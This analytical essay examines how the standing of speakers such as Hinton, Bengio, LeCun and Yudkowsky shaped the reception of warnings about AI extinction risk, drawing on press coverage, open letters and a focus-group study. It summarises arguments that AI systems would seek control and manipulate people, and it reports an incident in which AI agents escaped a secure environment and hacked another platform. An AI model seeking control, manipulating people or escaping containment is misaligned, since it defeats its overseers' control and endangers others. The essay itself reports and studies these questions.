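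The rest of Hinton's reasoning was older. He expected somebody to give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and thought the systems would soon find that gaining control is a useful subgoal whatever their other goals are. Omohundro had published this argument in 2008, using a chess robot as his example. Hinton added a vivid account of the fourth step, in which a machine that has read all of Machiavelli persuades people to pull levers it cannot reach.

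Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument, but he believed that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and would probably work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safety measures. He was glad that somebody was studying the problem, and he continued his own research.

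When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then made clear progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, its makers had changed little except to use more computing power and data. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

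Bengio also took up Hinton's point that digital systems exchange information much faster than people do. People speak at about 39 bits per second, so passing on one megabyte (eight million bits) by voice would take about 57 hours. Computers do it in a fraction of a second. Bengio concluded that machines with only the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman.

Russell's standing had therefore led Bengio to read the argument carefully, but it was a chatbot that changed what he worked on. Like the advances in machine perception that Selman described in 2015, the new evidence concerned the argument's first step, especially how soon capable machines would arrive. GPT-4's fluency showed little about whether such a machine would resist correction.

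AutoGPT, which Bengio mentions, did bear on the later steps. This program turned a language model into an agent that could pursue goals on the internet. Until then, a critic could say that Omohundro's reasoning did not apply to language models because they did not pursue goals. AutoGPT did not work very well, but it suggested that adding goals to a language model would be easy.

People do not always explain their own changes of mind accurately. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in May for part of his present reasoning, and worried colleagues may have influenced him more than he realised. But the order of events supports his account, because he signed the pause letter before Hinton left Google.

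### Which names the press and governments noticed

The Future of Life Institute's newsletter invited people to join Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in that order, in calling for a pause. The press mostly emphasized Elon Musk instead. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, printed the full letter under the headline *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). Reuters headlined a story about the letter's critics *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The emphasis had some justification, because Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, but it repeated what had happened in 2015, when reporters moved Musk and Hawking to the front of a list of AI researchers.

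In May the organisers made the researchers more prominent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" and began with the two Turing Award winners. On the center's list, since updated, 29 of the first 50 people are labelled "AI scientist" and 21 "other notable figures", including Bill Gates and the OpenAI chief executive, Sam Altman. Roose's headline in the *New York Times* nevertheless attributed the warning to "industry leaders", and he named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic before Hinton and Bengio.

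GPT-4 was the most capable public model on both dates, so the state of AI cannot explain much of the difference in reception. The signatories' reputations can explain some of it. TechHQ's *Generative AI fears "preposterously ridiculous" says godfather III* told readers that the signatories' experience gave such "wild language" its legitimacy, and that the support of two of the three prizewinners had added most to it. Hinton did not win his Nobel prize until 2024, but he was already famous enough as a "godfather of AI" to lend the statement weight. The texts also differed. Critics could attack the pause letter's request as unworkable, while the statement asked for nothing specific and was short enough for pollsters to put to the public.

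Well-known signatories helped to attract others. Brownell (2023) reports in *Doom, Inc* that in late May the retired AI researcher Ramón Brena received an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Researchers who signed partly because Hinton had done so were not giving a fully independent judgment.

The attention to individuals made some coverage less accurate. On 31 May, a headline on the BBC's website reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denies saying this. He had told the BBC that it was emotionally challenging to question work he had built his identity on.

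Governments were moving before the statement appeared. On 3 May an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) reported that the White House had summoned the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for the next day, and that European lawmakers were speeding up negotiations on new AI rules. Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation two weeks before he signed the statement. The statement cannot have caused any of this, and Hinton's resignation is unlikely to have done so in three days. Politicians had also seen ChatGPT, and they first invited the people who sold such systems, not the prizewinners. Warnings from scientists may have mattered more later in the year. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

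### Three prizewinners, two answers

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's main AI research team, also rejected them. Aidan Gomez told the Associated Press that the fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and GPT-4.

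When experts of this standing disagree, their credentials settle very little. Their disagreement does refute two claims that had been common since 2014, that nobody who understands AI is worried and that everybody who understands it must be. Their credentials also show that everyone involved could judge what GPT-4 did, but not who was right about machines that did not yet exist.

Suppose again, using the invented figures from Goldman's rule, that a listener starts by giving a 5% chance that the danger is serious, and that each prizewinner would warn with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.2 if it is not. Each warning multiplies the odds by 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and each refusal halves them (0.4 ÷ 0.8). If the three judged independently, two warnings and one refusal multiply the odds by 4.5, and the listener's estimate should rise to about 19%. If Bengio would have followed Hinton in any case, their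 two warnings count as one, the odds rise by only half, and the estimate should rise to about 7%. The right figure is probably between these, since Hinton and Bengio had worked closely together for decades and shared arguments. LeCun had done the same, which makes his refusal to follow them more informative.

According to VentureBeat, LeCun thought worried technology leaders were wrong to believe that superhuman AI was just around the corner and that it would have all the characteristics of current language models. Bengio had held much the same view as LeCun until the winter of 2022. Their dispute was largely about whether GPT-4 was an early version of dangerous superhuman AI or a different kind of system, an engineering question on which both men were specialists. Evidence from later systems could help to settle it, unlike the question of how a superhuman machine would treat people.

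Bengio suggests that equals with the same evidence can also disagree because they have different ideas of caution. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi both considered a nuclear chain reaction possible, and Fermi put the chance at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Scientists avoid asserting what they cannot support, whereas people who make decisions have to prepare for things that may never happen. LeCun and Bengio may have differed in this way too, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because LeCun put the danger far below 10%.

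### How each side explained the other

Critics could not dismiss Hinton and Bengio as outsiders to AI, so they questioned the motives behind the warnings instead. Ng's argument in 2015 had been about timing, but in October 2023 he told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports Hinton's reply that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit a conspiracy of large companies.

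LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" in a post that Futurism quotes, but he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were helping such people "inadvertently". He accepted that some of the company leaders were sincere, and put their error down to a "superiority complex" that made them think they could be trusted with powerful AI and the public could not.

The commercial explanation is plausible for some company heads. Strict licensing could protect a firm that already had a licence, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months after signing a letter that asked others to pause. It explains Bengio poorly, because he had never taken a job with a technology giant. Hinton had invested in Gomez's company, Cohere, which gave him a financial reason to keep quiet. He retired at 75, partly because of his age, so he gave up less by resigning than a younger researcher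 would have, but he did not profit from it either.

The companies also did not behave quite as the theory predicts. *Time* magazine found that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law while Altman was asking for regulation. This suggests that OpenAI was seeking rules of its own choosing more than inventing a danger to obtain strict ones. The question of commercial interest applies to the sceptics too, since LeCun's employer, Meta, gave away its models and stood to lose from limits on open-source AI.

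Bengio offered a psychological explanation for his colleagues' doubts about AI risk. People want to believe their work is good and find it painful to consider that it may be destructive, so they look for comforting arguments. He applied this to his own earlier views and conceded that he was probably still biased. The explanation is fair, but a similar one could also apply to scientists who warn of the risk, because a scientist may enjoy the thought of having built something powerful enough to end the world.

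Some of those worried about AI risk preferred to blame the disagreement on ignorance. Severin Field's survey of 111 experts seems to support them, since the least concerned knew the fewest safety concepts. But Field also found that the most concerned were slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance too. Ignorance should have mattered most on the claim that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but the experts differed least there. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave it an average of 3.7, and academics and industry staff both gave it about 3.4. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.6 and the others over 3. Safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme. Still, many of the others apparently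 accepted something close to the third step and did not find it alarming. LeCun cannot have been ignorant of the argument either, since he had been answering it in public since at least 2015.

Signature counts did not settle the dispute any better than motives did. In July 2023 the British Computer Society, the UK's professional body for computing, published an open letter saying that AI was a force for good, not an existential threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people from business, universities, public bodies and think tanks signed it. That was nearly four times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its release, but neither organiser counted the people who declined, and many of the society's signatories did no AI research. The letter also called for professional standards for people who work in AI. The society registers computing professionals, so it had an interest in presenting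 AI as something for its members to manage. In Gieryn's terms it was claiming territory, though professional standards may well be a good idea.

### The researchers who had warned already

The pause letter's first footnote cites sources for its claim that AI poses profound risks to society. The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and the next is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Within days, the four researchers objected to being cited alongside it.

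Gebru and Mitchell had jointly led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 Google told Gebru and her colleagues to take their names off the paper, which warned that language models absorb prejudice from their training text. Gebru set conditions for doing so and lost her job, though Google maintains that she resigned. Google forced Mitchell out soon afterwards.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as labels that distinguish synthetic media from real, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They said it also draws attention away from harm that is already happening: the theft of data, the exploitation of workers who filter disturbing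 material, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they train their systems and to answer for what the systems produce.

Part of the reply was about the speakers. Gebru and her colleagues attributed the letter to "longtermism", the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority, and described AI academics as mostly dependent on Silicon Valley's money. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology". Like the AAAI panel's remarks about science fiction, these descriptions do not answer any of the five steps.

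They also made the more serious charge that who was heard had depended on standing, sex and race. Mitchell told the Associated Press that she was upset by Hinton's silence during his decade in a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's dismissal. She called it "a privilege" to skip over present discrimination and worry about something further off. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) made the same case at length. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, told the magazine that people who fear extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape the harm that AI does now.

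The women had strong evidence for their own claims, based on measurements of a kind that nobody could make for the chance of extinction. Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Hinton defended himself by arguing that he was making a different claim. He told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. When *Rolling Stone* asked him about this, he said that discrimination needed urgent attention but that machines replacing humans would be worse. He said he had not commented on Gebru's dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

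He is right that the claims differ, so the episode is not strictly a messenger effect. Somebody could accept all of Gebru's findings and still doubt that AI will ever escape control. A prediction of extinction would also be news whoever made it. But his answer does not fully rebut the charge, because it does not explain why a senior man's fears about the future reached the front page in a week when well-measured findings about the present did not. Measuring how much sex and race contributed would require comparing people of equal standing, but different sex and race, who gave the same warning.

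The ethics researchers did have some access to the press and the White House. Gebru's dismissal received heavy press coverage, President Biden invited Buolamwini to discuss AI privately in the summer of 2023, and the White House supported an event at which Chowdhury's organisation had thousands of people look for flaws in chatbots. Bengio did not dismiss their subject. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he noted that he had discussed discrimination and the concentration of power in the past, and that he was "not an ethics expert". Their complaint continued after 2023. Futurism reports a more recent talk in which Bengio warned of future deception by AI but, according to a listener, said nothing about the fake videos already affecting public debate.

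### Counting who was quoted

Researchers have counted the people reporters quote about AI, but these counts cover AI in general, not extinction in particular. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites an earlier study of 30 years of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space, women were 6% of the experts, and reporters favoured experts from industry over those at universities. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* (2026) examined 4,132 sources in a broader sample of news stories and found that 24% were women.

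These figures fit the ethics researchers' complaint and show that the press relied on a few prominent men long before Hinton left Google. They do not show how much of the imbalance reporters caused. Most AI researchers are men, especially at senior levels, so the figures need to be compared with the share of women among the experts a reporter might reasonably have called. Tech Policy Press describes a habit that is harder to excuse, citing a *New York Times* story about a lawsuit against hate speech researchers. The story went on to discuss Musk's other lawsuits instead of the pressure on such researchers.

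Vicsek et al. (2026) took a more promising approach by asking how the sources that elite American newspapers cite are connected with the costs and benefits of AI they emphasise. A study that applied the same method only to extinction could help to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the subject, but it would still have to account for the effect of ChatGPT.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* compares news articles from the six months before the chatbot's release with those from the six months after. Coverage of AI rose about tenfold, focused more on experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger. The second period ran to the end of May 2023, so it also includes GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

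Bengio's career suggests that the Turing Award alone was not enough to draw wide attention to his warnings. He had held it for more than three years when ChatGPT came out, and he had been warning about autonomous weapons, biased data and lost jobs for even longer. Those warnings seem to have drawn far less attention than his signature did in 2023. By then he was making a more frightening claim, and millions of readers had tried ChatGPT, which made the claim easier to believe.

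## Authors outside academia and Nobel laureates: a book and several public statements, 2025–26

Yudkowsky had been making the AI risk argument for about two decades when Hinton and Bengio took it up in 2023, and he still had no degree, university post or major prize. In September 2025 he and a colleague published a book presenting the argument to the general public. Over the next ten months, Nobel laureates signed at least four public statements about AI. Only one was close to the book's subject, and it came out five weeks after the book, when AI capabilities were still much the same.

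### What reviewers of the book attacked

Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who has a bachelor's degree. The book defends every step of the AI risk argument in its strongest form. It argues that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals precisely, because they "grow" the system through training instead of designing each part, and that training favours systems that pursue goals, because they do better at hard tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares think these goals are almost certain to conflict with human survival, and that people would lose to a superintelligence as surely as they lose to a chess program. They want governments to halt the development of general AI everywhere.

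Some reviewers disputed the premises. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier objected that the book barely introduces the idea that AI will jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it, and never explains why such a jump is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get one try at controlling a superintelligence and will fail, because people rarely solve hard technical problems without learning from mistakes. Collier replied that if AI improves continuously, researchers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump. He is right that a machine that arrives slowly can still have the wrong goals, but without the jump it is hard to see why failure would be nearly certain.

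Collier also complained that the conclusion never changes. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand and thought its values would turn out alien. The book reaches the same conclusion about systems that learn from human text instead. If the conclusion follows from general principles about superintelligence, the odd behaviour of today's chatbots is little evidence for it. Lawfare, a law and national security site, likewise remarked that Yudkowsky's pessimism had stayed the same since 2022 while AI had changed a great deal. Jacob Aron in *New Scientist* called the argument "fatally flawed", and Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* found no scientific case for it.

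Others mostly objected to the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* accepted that the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. In a *Washington Post* review, excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Grace Byron complained that the book had belaboured arguments and too many fables. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) compared the parables to a school play about road safety. It also found a gap in the reasoning, since the book does not explain why safeguards would inevitably fail.

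Yudkowsky's lack of a doctorate, which had bothered people in 2008, hardly came up. Neither Collier nor The Spectator Australia mentioned it, while Byron called him a "philosopher and computer scientist" and both men "certainly experts in their field". The Spectator Australia mentioned his Harry Potter fan fiction but opened with his influence. He had helped the founders of DeepMind meet their first funder, and Sam Altman had credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. By 2025 his record seems to have given him some of the standing a degree would have given him earlier.

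The Spectator Australia's one objection about expertise was fair. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nuclear powers monitor AI research and attack countries that break the rules. The reviewer pointed out that they admit to stepping outside their expertise but still make confident recommendations. This is what Ballantyne means by epistemic trespassing, though it counts against their remedy, not their account of the danger.

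A few reviewers attacked the speakers. Stephen Marche in the *New York Times* compared the book to a Scientology manual, and Byron wrote that it often read like a letter from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer wrote instead that when a book's central claim is that everybody will die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct.

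### Borrowed standing

The publishers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cited expert authority to promote it. One description begins with the hundreds of "AI luminaries" who signed the extinction statement in 2023. Another introduces Yudkowsky and Soares as two signatories of that letter, and the British publisher's page calls them "pioneering researchers". The 2023 signatories had agreed only that extinction was a risk worth the world's attention, a far weaker claim than the book's title.

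The book also carried praise from Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan recommended it although he said he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. Bernanke's prize was for research on banks and financial crises, which gave him no special knowledge of whether an AI system would resist correction.

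Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten shows that standing had come to matter inside AI safety too. Alexander had compiled the 2015 list of researchers worried about AI risk, and had later advised on grants. When he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of a group with Harvard graduates or one with Hinton as its "celebrity spokesperson", MIRI answered that it had moral clarity.

### An evening at Harvard

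Soares spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how the audience responded. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that training on human text may help language models understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

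Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after. In one, they estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of the about 180 people present. The median estimate among those 89 rose from 50% to 70%.

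That figure makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the 50% and 70% are the midpoints of these bands. If the middle answer moves up one band, the median jumps 20 points, even if few other answers change. The mean rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
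|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All, including one person with none | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

People who already know an argument should change their estimates less when they hear it again, so the pattern is consistent with the audience responding to the content. But newcomers and knowledgeable people gave similar estimates before the event, and the newcomers' estimates were higher afterwards. If the newcomers had only learned what the others already knew, the two groups should have stayed close. An hour spent mainly with one advocate may have moved the newcomers further than wider reading would have. The small fall in the experts' estimates is very weak evidence because it comes from two people.

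The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' version did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. People who think the idea absurd probably did not attend, and nobody knows how they would have responded. Forty people answered only the first of the two surveys. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates falls from 33% to 22% (29 of 129).

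Kestin and Soares also had no control group. Some people might have given a higher answer the second time because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction or could guess what the speaker hoped for. To rule this out, Kestin and Soares would have needed a similar audience that answered twice without hearing the talk. To measure a messenger effect, they would have needed another audience that heard the same words from a different speaker. Everyone in the Harvard audience heard Soares, who was also one of the two people reporting the results.

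### Hinton's Nobel Prize

In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The prize was unusual because Hinton was a computer scientist and the work it honoured was directly relevant to his warnings. Someone who saw only the words "Nobel laureate in physics" might have grouped him with Hawking.

The prize gave Hinton no new evidence or expertise, and he had been warning of extinction since 2023. Anyone who found him more convincing because of the prize was therefore responding mostly to prestige, unless they had not known how good his research was. No one seems to have measured whether the prize made him more convincing, and AI was improving at the same time, which could have had the same effect.

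Journalists did call Hinton a Nobel laureate. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned his Nobel before his Turing Award when it reported a new statement that he and Bengio had signed. It also credited him with inventing backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which he helped popularise but did not invent. Bengio, who gave much the same warning, had shared the Turing Award but not the Nobel.

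### Four statements

| Statement | Who signed | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines, September 2025 | Laureates in chemistry, economics, physics and peace; AI researchers; former heads of state and government | Governments should agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Five laureates, AI researchers, technology founders, former US security officials | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
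| *We Must Act Now*, July 2026 | 16 laureates, economists, AI researchers, technology executives | AI could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, so leaders must prepare |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | More than a dozen laureates, other scientists and scholars | The world must end the arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons |

The peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the call for red lines at the United Nations. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* lists the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist Giorgio Parisi among the signatories. The signatories suggested negotiating over autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear warfare and AI that copies itself, but did not draft any rules. Governments do not appear to have agreed on any rules either, with less than a month left before the signatories' deadline.

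The October statement was the closest of the four to the AI risk argument. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, quoted the statement and reported more than 29,000 signatures, including former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen and former national security adviser Susan Rice. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the signatories wanted development to stop, but they did not have to agree that superintelligence would kill everyone and could sign because they feared for jobs or democracy.

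The proposed ban could be lifted only after "broad scientific consensus" about safety, which raises Gieryn's question of who counts as a scientist. If only AI researchers count, Bengio and LeCun would have to agree, while including physicists and economists would mean that some of the judges know little about how AI systems work. No government has adopted the ban, and companies have kept building more capable systems.

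*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI, has endorsers with a different kind of standing, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Teachers and actors can say how they want employers to use AI without knowing how a neural network works, but their unions' support is not evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

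### Economists on the economy

The economists' statement appeared on 13 July 2026. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed it in full. The statement has one sentence about AI, which "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and three about economic consequences and the need to prepare for them. It does not mention loss of control or extinction. Bengio and LeCun, who disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's survival, both signed it, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*.

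The economics laureates were speaking here about their own subject, except when they forecast AI progress. In that forecast they followed two of Ballantyne's recommendations by working with AI researchers and writing "may" and "could" throughout. Their 16 prizes support the claim that very powerful AI would disrupt the economy, but add little to the claim that such AI will arrive within ten years.

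Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, a report for *Fortune*, that the warning was credible rather than alarmist because of who was giving it. He had a point. The signatories were largely admitting that they could not foresee what would happen, and economists are well placed to know the limits of economic forecasts. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 prize in economics, had long played down fears about AI and jobs. As with Joy, their earlier reluctance makes their warning more informative. The Next Web adds that Acemoglu still doubts AI will move as fast as its promoters claim.

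The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) drew broad support partly because it commits its signatories to little. Axios noted that the organisers had kept it "tight and vague". Its signatories gave different reasons for supporting it. Michael Spence stressed uncertainty. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, thought societies might have only a few years to adapt. He was on leave at Anthropic, one of the companies pursuing artificial general intelligence. Acemoglu wanted to redirect AI, and he told followers on X that pursuing artificial general intelligence was in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

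A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had surveyed 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement could attract economists from all three groups because it mentioned both "large-scale job displacement" and "major gains in living standards". The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reported that no study had yet found a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole, though Federal Reserve Board researchers had found about 500,000 fewer American programming jobs than expected over three years.

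John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded to the substance of the statement. He objected that the signatories expected policymakers to act before having any idea what they were doing, and he was glad that nobody had "steered" the steam engine. The signatories' prizes could not help them answer this objection, because the statement proposed no policy that anyone could defend.

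The statement's most visible effect was publicity. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) mentions coverage by the *New York Times* and Reuters. Axios reported that the number of signatories had grown from just over 200 to nearly 2,000 within days. Neither the coverage nor the added signatures are evidence that a government changed its plans.

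### Nuclear weapons in Rome

The same week, more than 200 people attended the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held mostly at the papal summer residence outside Rome. In *AI for peace*, published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed its declaration on 16 July. They worried that combining AI with nuclear weapons would erode human control over decisions about humanity's survival. This existential risk does not require a machine with goals of its own, because an obedient system that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile could start a nuclear war.

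ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* quotes the physics laureate David Gross almost entirely on nuclear weapons. He considered the danger much greater than 30 years earlier, because arms control treaties had disappeared and nine countries had the bomb. He ended by urging people to remember their humanity and forget the rest, a line from the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. Gross won his prize for a theory of the force that binds quarks together, so even on nuclear weapons he was speaking more as a concerned scientist than as a specialist in strategy.

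The declaration was mainly about weapons, but some of the coverage emphasized the fear that AI would escape human control. Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, began with HAL 9000, the computer that defies its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and wrote that this fear was precisely what had brought the participants together. Three days later, Dumont (2026), in *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio*, described the declaration as a call to base AI on human dignity. Someone who read only the first article could have counted the laureates as supporters of the AI risk argument.

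The assembly now invites the public to sign the declaration on its website. The declaration has had no traceable effect on any country's weapons.

### Sixteen laureates or one opinion

Headline writers treated "Nobel laureate" as a qualification in itself. Newser and ICN put the laureates first without giving their fields, as did Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*, although most of the prizes in that case were in the relevant subject. Fame also carried over from computer science to economics. The Associated Press story in KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quoted only one signatory individually, the computer scientist Bengio, on the dangers of leaving the economy to market forces.

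As with Hawking, prestige attracted attention outside the field where people had earned it, but it is less clear that it made readers more likely to believe the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares lacked such prestige, but their book still became a *New York Times* bestseller, and most major newspapers reviewed it. Critics also had more to disagree with in a 256-page book than in the one sentence the October signatories endorsed, so the hostile reviews may reflect the length and boldness of the argument as much as the authors' standing.

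Long lists of laureates raise the problem of independence that Goldman described. Suppose each of 16 laureates would sign a warning with probability 0.5 if a danger is serious and 0.4 if it is not. One signature should raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is serious from 5% to about 6%. Sixteen independent signatures should raise it to about 65%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.25, for a combined factor of about 35.5. If the other 15 laureates would sign whenever the first did, the estimate should stay at about 6%. If the 16 signatures were independent but another 16 equally well-informed laureates had independently considered the warning and refused to sign, the estimate should fall from 65% to about 9%.

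Organisers of open letters rarely publish refusals. The Decoder noted that Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures, had not signed the economists' statement, but did not report whether anyone had asked him to. The call for red lines shares signatories with the October statement (Hinton and Bengio) and with the economists' statement (Acemoglu and Bengio), so adding up the signatures would count some people more than once.

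Signatories from different fields add independent judgments only when each draws on evidence from their own field. A labour economist who has studied how factory workers fared after robots arrived knows something about AI's likely effects that Hinton does not. But if the same economist signs a call to ban superintelligence, they are probably relying more on what Hinton and Bengio have said than on their own research.

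## Experiments with the public: named warnings, arguments and real incidents

Press coverage shows which speakers reporters chose to quote, but not which ones readers believed. To find that out, researchers have to show people different messages and record how they respond. In the summer of 2026, a research firm ran the test that comes closest to comparing the effect of a speaker's name with that of evidence. It replaced the warnings of three company heads in a script with an account of something AI systems had done.

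### Three names or one incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, one in late July and one in mid-August. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script in favour of AI safety rules and turned a dial to show how they felt about each passage. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophe, and ended with six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

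The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, the public learned the full extent of an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI had escaped from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into another company's platform. Engagious replaced the three names with this story and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most of the August participants had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified. The July groups had regarded the future dangers as conjecture, but the August groups did not find them implausible.

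The named warnings had given listeners only the opinions of three men with a large stake in the subject. The incident was a small example of the second step of the AI risk argument, since the agents did something their makers had not intended. It also showed agents getting past their makers' controls, but it did not show that agents could cause extinction. Listeners still had to trust the script's account, but a past event is much easier to check than a forecast.

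This kind of comparison became possible only recently. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Neri and Cozman argued in 2019 that some threats, such as existential risk, may be prominent more because of experts' statements than because of real incidents. Their argument was reasonable at the time, because there had been hardly any relevant incidents.

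The evidence from the focus groups is weak. Focus groups are small, and Engagious does not report how many people took part or how far their ratings moved. It did not assign people to the two scripts at random, so the August groups may have been easier to worry from the start. Engagious also made other changes to the script that could have helped. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

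The script also cited the three men as heads of AI companies, although Amodei had earlier been a machine learning researcher. Conservatives who were unmoved by them might have listened to scientists who didn't run companies. Persuading these conservatives also mattered less than it seems, because the July participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

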